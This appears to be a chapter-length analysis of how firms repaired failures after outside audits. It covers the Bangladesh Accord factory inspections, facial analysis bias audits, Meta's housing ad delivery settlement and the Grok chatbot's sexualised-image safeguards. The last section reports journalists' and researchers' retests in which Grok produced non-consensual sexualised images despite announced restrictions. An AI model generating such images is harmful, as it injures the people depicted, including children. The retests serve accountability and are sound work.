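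Relying on internal audit would also have been risky at SVB, where supervisors did not formally judge the department ineffective until May 2022. The inspector general reports that supervisors review internal audit departments roughly once every three years, and suggests that the Fed consider reviewing them more often. SVB's assets about tripled in 2020 and 2021, so a good rating for its auditors could have been badly out of date well before the next review.

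## Factory safety repairs under the Bangladesh Accord

Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,130 people. A few months earlier, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of those factories, Phantom Apparel, for a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), an association of companies that monitors working conditions at its members' suppliers. *More for show than safety*, by the human rights lawyers' group ECCHR, accepts that TÜV Rheinland may not have been hired to assess the building's structure, but asks why its report then described the construction quality as good. BSCI admitted that its audits did not cover building safety, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *BSCI 10th Anniversary Shame over Rana Plaza*. A clothing brand that read the Phantom report could easily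 have assumed that someone had checked whether the building was safe.

Within weeks of the collapse, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding five-year contract. About 40 brands signed at first, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Brands and unions have renewed the arrangement three times, most recently in November 2023.

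### How the contract works

Each brand lists its suppliers in Bangladesh, and the Accord's engineers inspect them for fire, electrical and structural hazards. The factory's owner and the brands that buy from it then write a corrective action plan, which includes how they will pay for the repairs. Once the chief safety inspector approves the plan, the Accord publishes it with the inspection reports and updates it as work proceeds. Anyone can therefore check whether a factory has removed the locked gates from its exits.

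According to the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017), a finding starts as "in progress", becomes "pending verification" when the factory reports a repair, and becomes "corrected" only after an engineer has confirmed the work. By 2017 the Accord had more than 100 engineers, who visited each factory every three or four months. They found that about 23% of reported repairs were missing or inadequate. In April 2017, 9,180 findings from first inspections were waiting for a check, so at that rate roughly 2,100 still needed work. The failure rate had been about 20% in late 2015, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016), so factories had not started reporting more accurately, even though they knew an engineer would come.

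If a factory does too little to make repairs, first the Accord and then the brands warn it. If the warnings fail, every signatory brand has to stop buying from it. Suppose a factory makes $50,000 a year in profit from each of eight signatory brands and needs a $300,000 sprinkler system. If only one brand left because of the missing sprinklers, the owner might accept losing $50,000 a year. Losing all eight would reduce profit by $400,000 a year, more than the sprinklers cost.

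By April 2017 the Accord had used this procedure on 578 suppliers. Brands had dropped 71 of them, and 192 had met the Accord's demands and returned to normal status. By September 2024 brands had dropped 233 suppliers in total, and 448 had returned to normal status, according to the International Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2024).

The contract also requires brands to agree prices and other terms that make the repairs affordable. They can, for instance, offer loans, guarantee orders or pay for the work directly. By 2017 brands had officially reported helping in only 58 cases. Brand and union representatives agreed that the true number was probably higher, but disagreed about whether a lack of money was a major cause of delay. A separate fund committed $1.4 million to repairs at 21 factories. Nine of these broke the terms of their grants by not completing the repairs. No signatory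 brand was buying from those nine, so they had no such orders to lose. The sample is small, but it suggests that money may not be enough without the threat of lost business.

Unions can take a brand to arbitration if it does not meet its obligations under the Accord. In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI, the two global unions that had signed the Accord, brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that the brands had not made their suppliers meet repair deadlines or helped to make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled before the arbitrators decided these claims, and their names remain confidential. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. Most of this money went towards correcting the original failure, unlike the American payments to Brazil in the cotton dispute.

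### What factories repaired, and when

The percentages in this table, calculated from the Accord's published counts, cover hazards from both first and later inspections.

| Date | Hazards found | Repairs engineers had confirmed | Confirmed repairs plus those factories had reported | Factories behind schedule | Factories with every hazard from the first inspection repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
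| November 2015 | 95,293 | 29% | 50% | 1,182 | 2 |
| April 2017 | 126,560 | 64% | 74% | 1,360 | 61 |
| September 2024 | 138,204 | 82% | 89% | 942 | 572 |

A single overdue repair puts a factory behind schedule, so the count of late factories makes progress look worse than it was. Of the 1,360 late factories in April 2017, 791 had completed or reported more than three-quarters of their repairs. Progress percentages can make a factory look safer than it is, because a factory that has fixed 49 of 50 findings scores 98% even if the remaining one is a missing fire alarm. By September 2024, the factories first inspected in 2014 had an average progress rate of 98%, but only 352 of the 755 had finished their repairs. Another 259 were still working on theirs, and 144 had become ineligible to supply signatory brands.

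The International Accord's figures for September 2024 show which repairs factories had left until last:

| Hazard or requirement | Factories affected | Still outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Lockable or collapsible gates | 1,015 | 0.5% |
| Goods stored in exit routes | 1,040 | 1% |
| No lightning protection | 1,322 | 6% |
| Unsafe openings from exit stairs | 1,188 | 13% |
| No diagram of the electrical system | 1,352 | 27% |
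| Detailed engineering assessment of the building | 1,550 | 41% |
| Fire alarm and detection system | 1,565 | 66% |
| Sprinklers or other fire suppression | 1,242 | 72% |

The last three rows include work that factories had finished but engineers had not yet approved, so they overstate how much was still undone. Even so, engineers had confirmed a working fire alarm in only about a third of the factories that needed one.

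Factories did the cheap repairs first, as states do after human rights rulings, but some of the factories' cheap repairs were also among the most valuable. Removing a gate, for example, costs very little and can save everyone on a floor. In 2012, more than 250 workers died in a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Pakistan because bars on the exits and windows trapped them, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign.

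Alarms and sprinklers are expensive and complicated to install. A factory has to get the system's design approved first, and the finished system then has to pass several tests. Structural work can take even longer. The engineering assessment, which includes testing the concrete, takes about 45 days, but in 2017 it usually needed four to six rounds of review before the factory could start strengthening the building. In the early years, factories also struggled to find qualified engineers and waited a long time for laboratory tests.

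These delays support Chayes and Chayes's view that much non-compliance comes from a lack of capacity. But they do little to explain why 259 factories had still not finished repairs about ten years after their first inspection. Most owners had had time to find an engineer by then, so cost or a lack of pressure is a likelier explanation.

### Comparison with other programmes

Two other programmes inspected Bangladeshi garment factories after Rana Plaza, to a standard agreed with the Accord. A group of North American companies ran the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, and the government handled most of the remaining export factories. The Alliance handed over its roughly 600 factories in 2018 after completing 90% of its corrective action plans, according to *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* in The Financial Express. The Accord's figure in early 2019 was 89%.

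The government claimed that 29% of repairs were complete at the factories it oversaw. But 346 of the 400 factories in its own database had completed no more than 20% of their repairs, according to *Bangladesh Government's Safety Inspection Agencies Not Ready to Take Over Accord's Work* (2019), a report by the Clean Clothes Campaign and other groups. These groups had witnessed the signing of the Accord and wanted it to continue, but their bias can't account for a gap this large.

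The Alliance had about the same repair rate as the Accord, even though unions were not parties to its agreement. This suggests that the joint threat from buyers matters more than who runs the programme. However, the two programmes shared some factories (274 in 2015), so each may have benefited from the other's pressure. The factories overseen by the government also differed from the start, since they did not supply the brands in either programme and many probably had less money for repairs.

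Threats from buyers also have limited effect because a factory can look for other customers. Only the government can close a factory, so neither the Accord nor the Alliance could do so. The Alliance dropped one factory, Anzir Apparels, for making too little progress on problems including its fire alarm and emergency exits. The factory closed in 2016, later reopened, and caught fire in March 2019. The Clean Clothes Campaign found that about half of the 114 critically unsafe factories the Accord had dropped were still open under the government's programme, whose records showed no repairs.

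Research on ordinary supplier audits supports several parts of the Accord's design. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2020), in *Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains*, analysed thousands of audits by one large auditing company. Suppliers improved more when they faced a greater risk of exposure and when their buyers were more sensitive to it. They also improved more when the monitoring programme took a cooperative approach and used highly trained auditors, especially when it did both. The Accord published each factory's failures, sent engineers, and had staff who helped factories write and carry out their repair plans. But the study found only associations, and the buyers who chose better monitoring may also have had better suppliers.

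### The transfer to a local council

The Bangladeshi government tried to end the Accord's work through the country's Supreme Court, arguing that its own agencies were ready to take over. In 2019, when the Accord's Dhaka office faced possible closure, the Accord reached a deal with the garment manufacturers' association that let it operate for another 281 days, Just Style reported. On 1 June 2020 the office handed its work to the Ready-Made Garment (RMG) Sustainability Council, a new local body. Unions hold a third of the seats on the council, alongside brands and factory owners, down from half in the Accord's governance.

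The pandemic makes it hard to judge the council's early performance. The Daily Star's *Not much done since Accord left* reports that 1,039 factories still had repairs to finish more than a year and a half after the handover, a total that had hardly changed. In the Worker Rights Consortium's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), three labour groups warned that the owners' power over the council was putting workers' lives at risk. Chua's *Bangladesh* (2025) reports their complaint that the council drops fewer factories because it has weakened its sanctions. They also accuse it of failing to withdraw export permits from unsafe factories. The organisations running the programme replied that they had put more resources into helping factories make repairs, so fewer cases required such penalties.

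Brands now drop factories less often. The total dropped rose from 7 to 71 in the 16 months to April 2017, but only from 229 to 233 in the nine months to September 2024. Some decline is natural, because the most stubborn owners probably left early. But 942 factories were behind schedule in 2024, so there were still many that the council could have considered for stronger sanctions.

Accident figures do not clearly show whether factories became safer. Moazzem and Ahmed (2023), in *Emerging Concerns of Occupational Safety and Health of the RMG Industry*, cite fire service figures of 177 accidents in export garment factories in 2020 and 180 in 2021, but the Clean Clothes Campaign's count of publicly reported accidents had fallen.

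By June 2026 the programme covered 1,773 factories, and engineers had confirmed the repair of 81% of 156,325 hazards, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The total was 88% including repairs that factories had reported but engineers had not yet checked. Engineers had confirmed 92% of electrical repairs and 74% of structural ones, but only 55% of fire alarm repairs and 52% of fire suppression repairs. The overall figures were almost the same in September 2024, although new factories keep joining with long lists of repairs. The council reported 91% in April 2023, but it changed its method of calculating progress in January 2026, so the apparent fall does not mean that factories got worse.

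The overall figures exclude boilers, which the Accord did not originally inspect. It began piloting boiler inspections after a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Failing workers by design*. In August 2016, the factory's published remediation plan still listed more than 40 uncorrected problems. The plan did not cover boilers, so completing it would not necessarily have prevented the explosion. TÜV Rheinland also inspected the factory, but its report did not mention the Accord's public findings.

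Boiler inspections have since produced another 23,871 findings. Factories say they have dealt with 73% of these, but engineers have confirmed only 13%, leaving about 14,000 reported repairs unchecked. If boiler repairs fail inspection as often as other repairs did in 2017, more than 3,000 of the unchecked repairs are missing or inadequate. Including boilers would lower the overall confirmed rate from 81% to about 72%.

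A factory can keep operating while it waits for a working fire alarm, but the council handles the most dangerous boilers differently. By June 2026, it had found critical defects in 641 boilers, and none of them was running with a critical defect unrepaired. Engineers had confirmed repairs to 51%, another 36% were out of use until their owners repaired them, and 13% had shut down permanently.

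## Facial analysis and housing advertisements: two early audits of commercial AI

Factories could lose their biggest customers under the Bangladesh Accord. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested commercial facial analysis software in 2017, had no such power over the companies selling it and could only publish their results. All three companies they named had improved their software by the next test, in August 2018. Facebook, now Meta, was slower to address discrimination in its housing advertisements, even though civil rights groups and the US government both sued it.

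### Three companies named and two not named

Facial analysis software estimates attributes such as age and gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service. Standard test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so a classifier could score well overall even if it often failed on darker ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and labelled each by gender and skin type.

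Microsoft's classifier had an overall error rate of 6.3%, but it misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. IBM's and Face++'s classifiers each misclassified more than a third of the darker-skinned women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered.

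| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos could have read *Gender Shades* too, since the press had covered it widely six months earlier. Their high error rates suggest that a company responds more to seeing its own name in an audit than to learning that its industry has a problem. But the comparison covers only five companies. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their error rates may have been even higher then, and the other three may have updated their software for other reasons.

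IBM had tested its new version on its own collection of parliamentary photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini retested it, they found a rate nearly five times as high. Differences in the photographs and in how the two tests counted uncertain answers may explain much of the gap. Without the retest, though, a customer who relied on IBM's figure would have thought the repair was almost complete.

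### Amazon's objections

Birhane and colleagues note that external auditors often face scepticism about their methods once they publish, as happened with Amazon. Matt Wood, a senior manager in its cloud business, objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested facial analysis, whereas police use facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. He also said that they had used an outdated version of the software. Amazon had tested a newer version on more than 12,000 images and found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. For police work, Amazon recommended accepting only matches with a confidence score of at least 99%.

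Buolamwini replied that if one of a company's face products is biased, customers have reason to doubt the others. The audit had also tested the version Amazon was selling at the time. Dozens of AI researchers later defended the audit in an open letter and called on Amazon to stop selling the technology to police.

Wood was right that an error rate for guessing gender cannot be read as an error rate for matching faces. Amazon's test is less convincing, because a breakdown by ethnicity alone can hide a problem that mainly affects women. In the August 2018 test, Amazon's classifier misclassified the gender of 31.4% of darker-skinned women but only 1.3% of darker-skinned men. The error rate for the two groups together was about 15%. The recommended confidence threshold protects people only if customers use it. A sheriff's office in Oregon, then the best-known police user of Amazon's software,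 told the news site Gizmodo that it did not use a threshold.

### Accuracy and whether to use the product

The parliamentary photographs were mostly clear portraits of people facing the camera, so a low error rate on them is weak evidence of accuracy on blurred security footage. The test also used only two gender categories. A company could fix every error the test found and still sell a product that fails in ordinary use.

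Even a product that works equally well for everyone may be bad to deploy. Suppose a police force wants to identify everyone at a protest. More accurate software would protect people who were not there by making fewer false matches, but it would also make surveillance of those who were there more effective. Raji and Buolamwini warned that the threats to privacy and civil liberties do not shrink as error rates become more equal across groups.

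The companies' later decisions concerned how the technology was used more than how accurate it was. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police until a federal law governed it, and Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use, which it extended indefinitely in 2021. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that classified faces by gender, although Microsoft had nearly eliminated the errors that *Gender Shades* found.

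### Removing the targeting options

A Facebook advertiser first chooses who is eligible to see an advertisement, which is called targeting. Facebook's software then selects which of those people see it, which is called delivery.

Civil rights groups sued Facebook because its targeting let advertisers keep housing advertisements away from particular groups. In the 2019 settlement of *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Facebook*, the company promised to stop using protected characteristics such as race and gender to generate audiences (Lesley and Himes, 2020). Facebook removed targeting options including age, gender, ZIP code and "multicultural affinity" for housing, employment and credit advertisements, according to Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Makes Changes to Housing, Employment, and Credit Ads*.

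Facebook also had to change Lookalike Audience, a tool that found users similar to those on an advertiser's customer list. Its replacement, Special Ad Audience, did much the same without using the protected characteristics directly. Sapiezynski and colleagues compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022) and found that the replacement still produced biased audiences. If a landlord's customers are mostly white, people who resemble them in other ways will often be white too, even if the software never considers race. Facebook's new tool was a substitution, like the second American export tax break.

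The settlement largely did not address how Facebook delivered advertisements. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought advertisements with identical targeting and budgets and looked at who saw them. The audience was 90% male for lumber jobs and 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs. They also made some images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. Delivery remained skewed, which showed that Facebook's software was steering the advertisements before users could react to them.

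The skew comes from the auction that decides which advertisement fills each space. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose a landlord's advertisement has a bid of 1 and a quality score of 0.01, and Facebook predicts a 4% chance that Ana will click and a 2% chance that Ben will. The advertisement is worth 0.05 in Ana's auction and 0.03 in Ben's. If a rival advertisement is worth 0.04 in both, only Ana sees the landlord's advertisement. When such predictions differ on average between racial groups, so does access to housing advertisements, even if the landlord targeted everyone.

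### The second settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination in March 2019, the same month as the first settlement. The charge covered ad delivery as well as targeting. The Justice Department sued in June 2022 and settled the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the lawsuit was the first federal case to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

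Meta denied any wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. That was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the settlement mattered for the changes it required. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing and keep the 2019 targeting limits. It also had to build a "variance reduction system" so that the people who saw a housing advertisement would more closely resemble those eligible to see it.

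Nobody knew how well such a system could work, so Meta and the government put off setting its targets. If they didn't agree on targets by the end of 2022, the settlement would lapse and the government could resume litigation. This gave Meta a reason to negotiate seriously and the government six months to see test results before committing to numbers. They agreed on the targets in early January 2023.

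### How the system measures and reduces variance

The system compares two sets of shares. For each group *g*, the eligible ratio *E* is the group's share of all the advertisements that eligible users saw on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio *D* is its share of the times that users saw this particular advertisement. Each showing is called an impression. The variance is

*V* = ½ Σ |*E*(*g*) − *D*(*g*)|,

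with the sum taken over all groups. It is roughly the fraction of impressions that Meta would have to move from one group to another to make the shares match.

Suppose the eligible ratios are 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, and an advertisement's delivery ratios are 10%, 15%, 65% and 10%. The differences are 10, 5, 15 and 0 percentage points, so the variance is 15%. If Meta changes delivery to 16%, 18%, 56% and 10%, the variance falls to 6%.

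Meta's system reduces the variance by changing the bids. Doubling the landlord's bid in Ben's auction, for instance, would raise the advertisement's value from 0.03 to 0.05, enough to beat the rival. The system can also lower bids for groups that have seen the advertisement too often. It makes these changes using a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement, without receiving the user's race or gender.

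Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. Austin (2023) explains in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta adds privacy protections to the race estimates so that nobody can use them to identify individuals.

The baseline also gives more weight to people who spend more time on Facebook, because the eligible ratio counts impressions. If 100 eligible men each see 300 advertisements a month and 100 eligible women each see 100, the men's eligible ratio is 75%, so an advertisement that men see three times as often as women has no variance.

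The government's original complaint alleged discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the measurements and targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

### The targets and the reviewer

The targets required a certain share of housing advertisements to stay within a variance of 10%, and a lower share to stay within 5%. They became stricter during 2023. For advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, the share that had to stay within a 10% variance for sex rose from 82.6% in April to 91.7% in December, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update With Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023). The table compares the final targets with the results for May to August 2024 in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

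| Variance limit | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta proposed the outside reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, and paid for its work. But the Justice Department could reject Meta's candidate, and the court would choose if the two sides could not agree. This made Guidehouse more independent than the consultant Boeing could choose for itself in 2025.

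Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each housing advertisement and got exactly Meta's results, but it used totals supplied by Meta, so this checked only Meta's arithmetic and not the totals themselves. Guidehouse also tested Meta's methods on an artificial dataset. It found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning a user to a racial group, but accepted Meta's 50% cut-off as standard practice. In the real data, some samples of eligible users were too small and some impressions were missing from the calculations. Guidehouse calculated that these problems together could not have changed the verdict, because Meta had beaten the targets by a wide enough margin.

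If Meta had missed a target, it would have had to explain the cause and describe its repairs, but it would not have been fined automatically. The parties could have begun dispute resolution only after two consecutive failures, covering eight months, and they would have had to negotiate before anyone could go to court.

### Thirty-six pairs of advertisements

Imana and colleagues tested the system using only tools available to ordinary advertisers. They ran each advertisement twice, once with the variance reduction system and once without. Declaring an advertisement as housing switches the system on, and advertisers must declare all housing advertisements, so the researchers could not run a real one with the system off. They instead used advertisements for things like hair products, golf and university courses, and declared them as housing only when they wanted the system on. They drew audiences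 from North Carolina voter records, which list race and gender, and spent up to $20 on each advertisement.

The system greatly reduced variance by race, which fell from above 10% in all 18 comparisons to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender needed less reduction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system.

Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging delivery across the advertisements that used the system. This makes the test partly circular, because those advertisements tend to be close to their own average. But the system pulled advertisements with very different audiences towards the same mix, which would be hard to explain if it did nothing.

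On average, Meta's system also reduced an advertisement's reach by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. Six of the comparisons used a hair product advertisement that would normally go mostly to Black women. In four of these, both groups being compared saw less of it. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the gap narrows when the better-served group loses access and nobody gains. Their own approach, based on splitting an advertisement's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did. The extra cost therefore came from Meta's design and was avoidable.

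The settlement's targets allowed this because they measured only variance. They also counted impressions instead of people. If women account for half the eligible impressions, Meta could show an advertisement to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times, and still record a variance of zero.

Each advertisement counted equally, however many people saw it. Meta could therefore have met the race target of 81% while leaving the largest 19% of advertisements untouched. In a sample of almost 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. Imana and colleagues describe this as a loophole but have no evidence that Meta used it. Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence that Meta did not, because advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions did slightly better than the wider group, but the figures do not separate out the very largest advertisements.

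### Job and credit advertisements

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements in October 2023, without binding targets. Imana and colleagues tested this extension by running the hair product advertisement on three audiences. Black users made up 43% to 44% of those who saw it when the researchers declared it as a housing advertisement, and 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit advertisement. The second range was not far below the 60% to 65% it reached with the system off.

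This small test used only one advertisement, but it compared Meta's system, under the same name, with and without enforceable targets. It suggests that much of the system's effect came from the targets. Advertisers and job seekers could not have learned from Meta's announcements that the voluntary version was weaker.

A more basic criticism is that the system corrects Meta's predictions without asking users what they want. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends letting people state their preferences about advertisements for economic opportunities, instead of relying on the platform's guess about what is relevant to them. Someone looking for a flat could then ask to see housing advertisements, even if Meta predicts they won't click on them.

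### After the settlement expired

The court's supervision and Meta's duties under the settlement were limited to a four-year term that ran until 27 June 2026. Meta did not have to pass a final test before the term ended, whereas Wells Fargo had to satisfy the Federal Reserve before it would lift the bank's growth cap.

Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the system would continue after June. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists the first five reviewer reports, although the settlement called for one every four months. Meta remains bound by the Fair Housing Act, and the government's promise not to sue over the same issues has also expired. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that unintentionally harm a protected group. A new federal case over ad delivery is therefore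 unlikely for now, though private groups can still sue.

The targeting limits were still in place shortly before the term ended, according to a copy of Meta's help page that ConductAtlas (2026) captured on 31 May. If Meta restored the targeting options it had removed, advertisers would see them when setting up a campaign. They would probably not notice if Meta weakened the delivery system, because Meta does not tell them how it adjusts their bids. Another round of paired advertisements could detect that change, and running all 36 pairs at $20 per advertisement would cost $1,440.

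## Repairs to AI model safeguards and what retests found

Raji and Buolamwini could retest facial analysis software with the original photographs, because the software could give only two answers for each face. A chatbot or image generator accepts requests in any wording, so its developer can block every example an auditor reports and still leave most of the failure unfixed. Outsiders have repeatedly tested the chatbot Grok's limits on sexualised images and the protections meant to stop leading models from helping people build weapons.

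### Grok's image tool

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers Grok inside the social network X and as a separate app and website. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok's account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that there were at least 1.8 million such images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a total of about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children, as Jahangir (2026) notes in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*.

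X and xAI then restricted the tool in stages. The table is based on Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, and an October update from Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could make or edit images | Grok on X, but not the separate app |
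| 14 January | No editing of photographs to show real people in revealing clothing | Worldwide |
| 14 January | No newly generated images of real people in revealing clothing | Countries where such images are illegal |
| January | No making or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing | The separate Grok service, after talks with Ofcom |
| By October | No pornographic images, and no sexually explicit conversations with companion chatbots | The separate Grok service, for users in the UK |

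The first restriction limited who could make the images but did not change the tool itself. Fortune (2026) explained that paying users are in theory easier to identify because their card details are on file. That might deter some people, but it did not protect a woman whose photograph a subscriber chose to alter. The later restrictions did address the images, although X did not say in which countries it considered them illegal.

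### Retests by journalists and researchers

Reuters tested Grok as soon as X announced the January changes. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, telling Grok that the person had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. They tried again on 27 and 28 January, and Grok produced images in 29 of 43 attempts.

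The failure rate fell from 82% to 67%. If the software had not changed, samples this small would still show a gap of that size roughly one time in ten. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked what they had changed between the two rounds.

Even the 67% figure may overstate how well the safeguard worked. Grok withheld the images in 24 of the 98 attempts, but it said the request was inappropriate in only seven of them. In other cases it gave no answer, showed a generic error or produced pictures of somebody else. Some of these apparent refusals could have been malfunctions.

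X's repair worked on Grok's public account, which Reuters found was no longer posting sexualised images on the earlier scale. This matters to victims because a public post can spread quickly. But the chatbot still made such images when users asked in private, and those users could share them elsewhere.

Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This is good evidence that the restrictions had not ended such use, but it does not give a failure rate because it does not compare the requests Grok fulfilled with those it refused.

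Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Other developers evidently knew how to stop plain requests like these, so a lack of technical means does not explain xAI's slow progress well. A lack of staff might explain it, but xAI controlled its own staffing. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

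In June, WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and xAI removed the links that WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Removing those links helped the women in the pictures but did not stop Grok from making new deepfakes, which WIRED had found it was still doing, according to Social Media Today.

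### What regulators and a Dutch court achieved

Some governments relaxed their measures because of X's announcement. Officials in the Philippines and Malaysia lifted blocks on Grok, Reuters reports, though its reporters were still getting sexualised images from most of their prompts. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's changes "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features, and whether X submitted a risk report before deploying them.

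Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, went to court alongside a victim support fund because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. According to Jahangir, the case depended on a retest. On 9 March, X and xAI wrote to Offlimits categorically denying that Grok could still produce sexualised images of people without their consent. The same day, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video of a real person from a single photograph.

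The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 26 March that the video raised reasonable doubt about the companies' assurances. One video cannot show how often a safeguard fails, but the companies had said that such failures no longer happened at all. The court also noted that xAI had argued both that Grok could no longer generate child abuse material and that nobody could give a 100% guarantee.

xAI told the court that it could not stop all abuse and that the court should not penalise it for what malicious users did, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The court answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images. It ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and to explain to Offlimits in writing how it had complied. It also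 barred X from offering Grok on its platform while the violations continued.

The penalty for disobeying the order was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A company that ignored the order would reach the maximum in 100 days, and further delay would cost it nothing more unless a court set a new penalty. Under the Federal Reserve's growth cap, by contrast, Wells Fargo lost more with each year of delay.

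During the hearing, Grok's representatives asked the claimants to share their findings so that the company could adjust the service. Welingelichte Kringen's *Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits* reports that Robbert Hoving, the director of Offlimits, objected that companies should examine the risks before release and that adjusting commands had not solved the problem. The request was reasonable, since a developer can hardly repair a failure it has not seen. But Hoving was right that a list of successful prompts would mainly help xAI block those prompts.

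By October, nine months into its investigation, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence and was deciding whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. It had not yet made a provisional finding, which it must issue and let X respond to before it can rule against the company. Ofcom had still obtained several repairs. For example, it found that accounts without age verification could sometimes open pornography on X. X changed its service, and Ofcom removed the issue from the investigation while continuing to monitor the age checks.

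Ofcom also persuaded the company, by then called SpaceXAI, to restrict the separate Grok service. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images there because the law does not fully cover chatbots. The company's reasons for agreeing are unclear. It may have wanted to avoid a stricter law, or found the UK restrictions easy to make.

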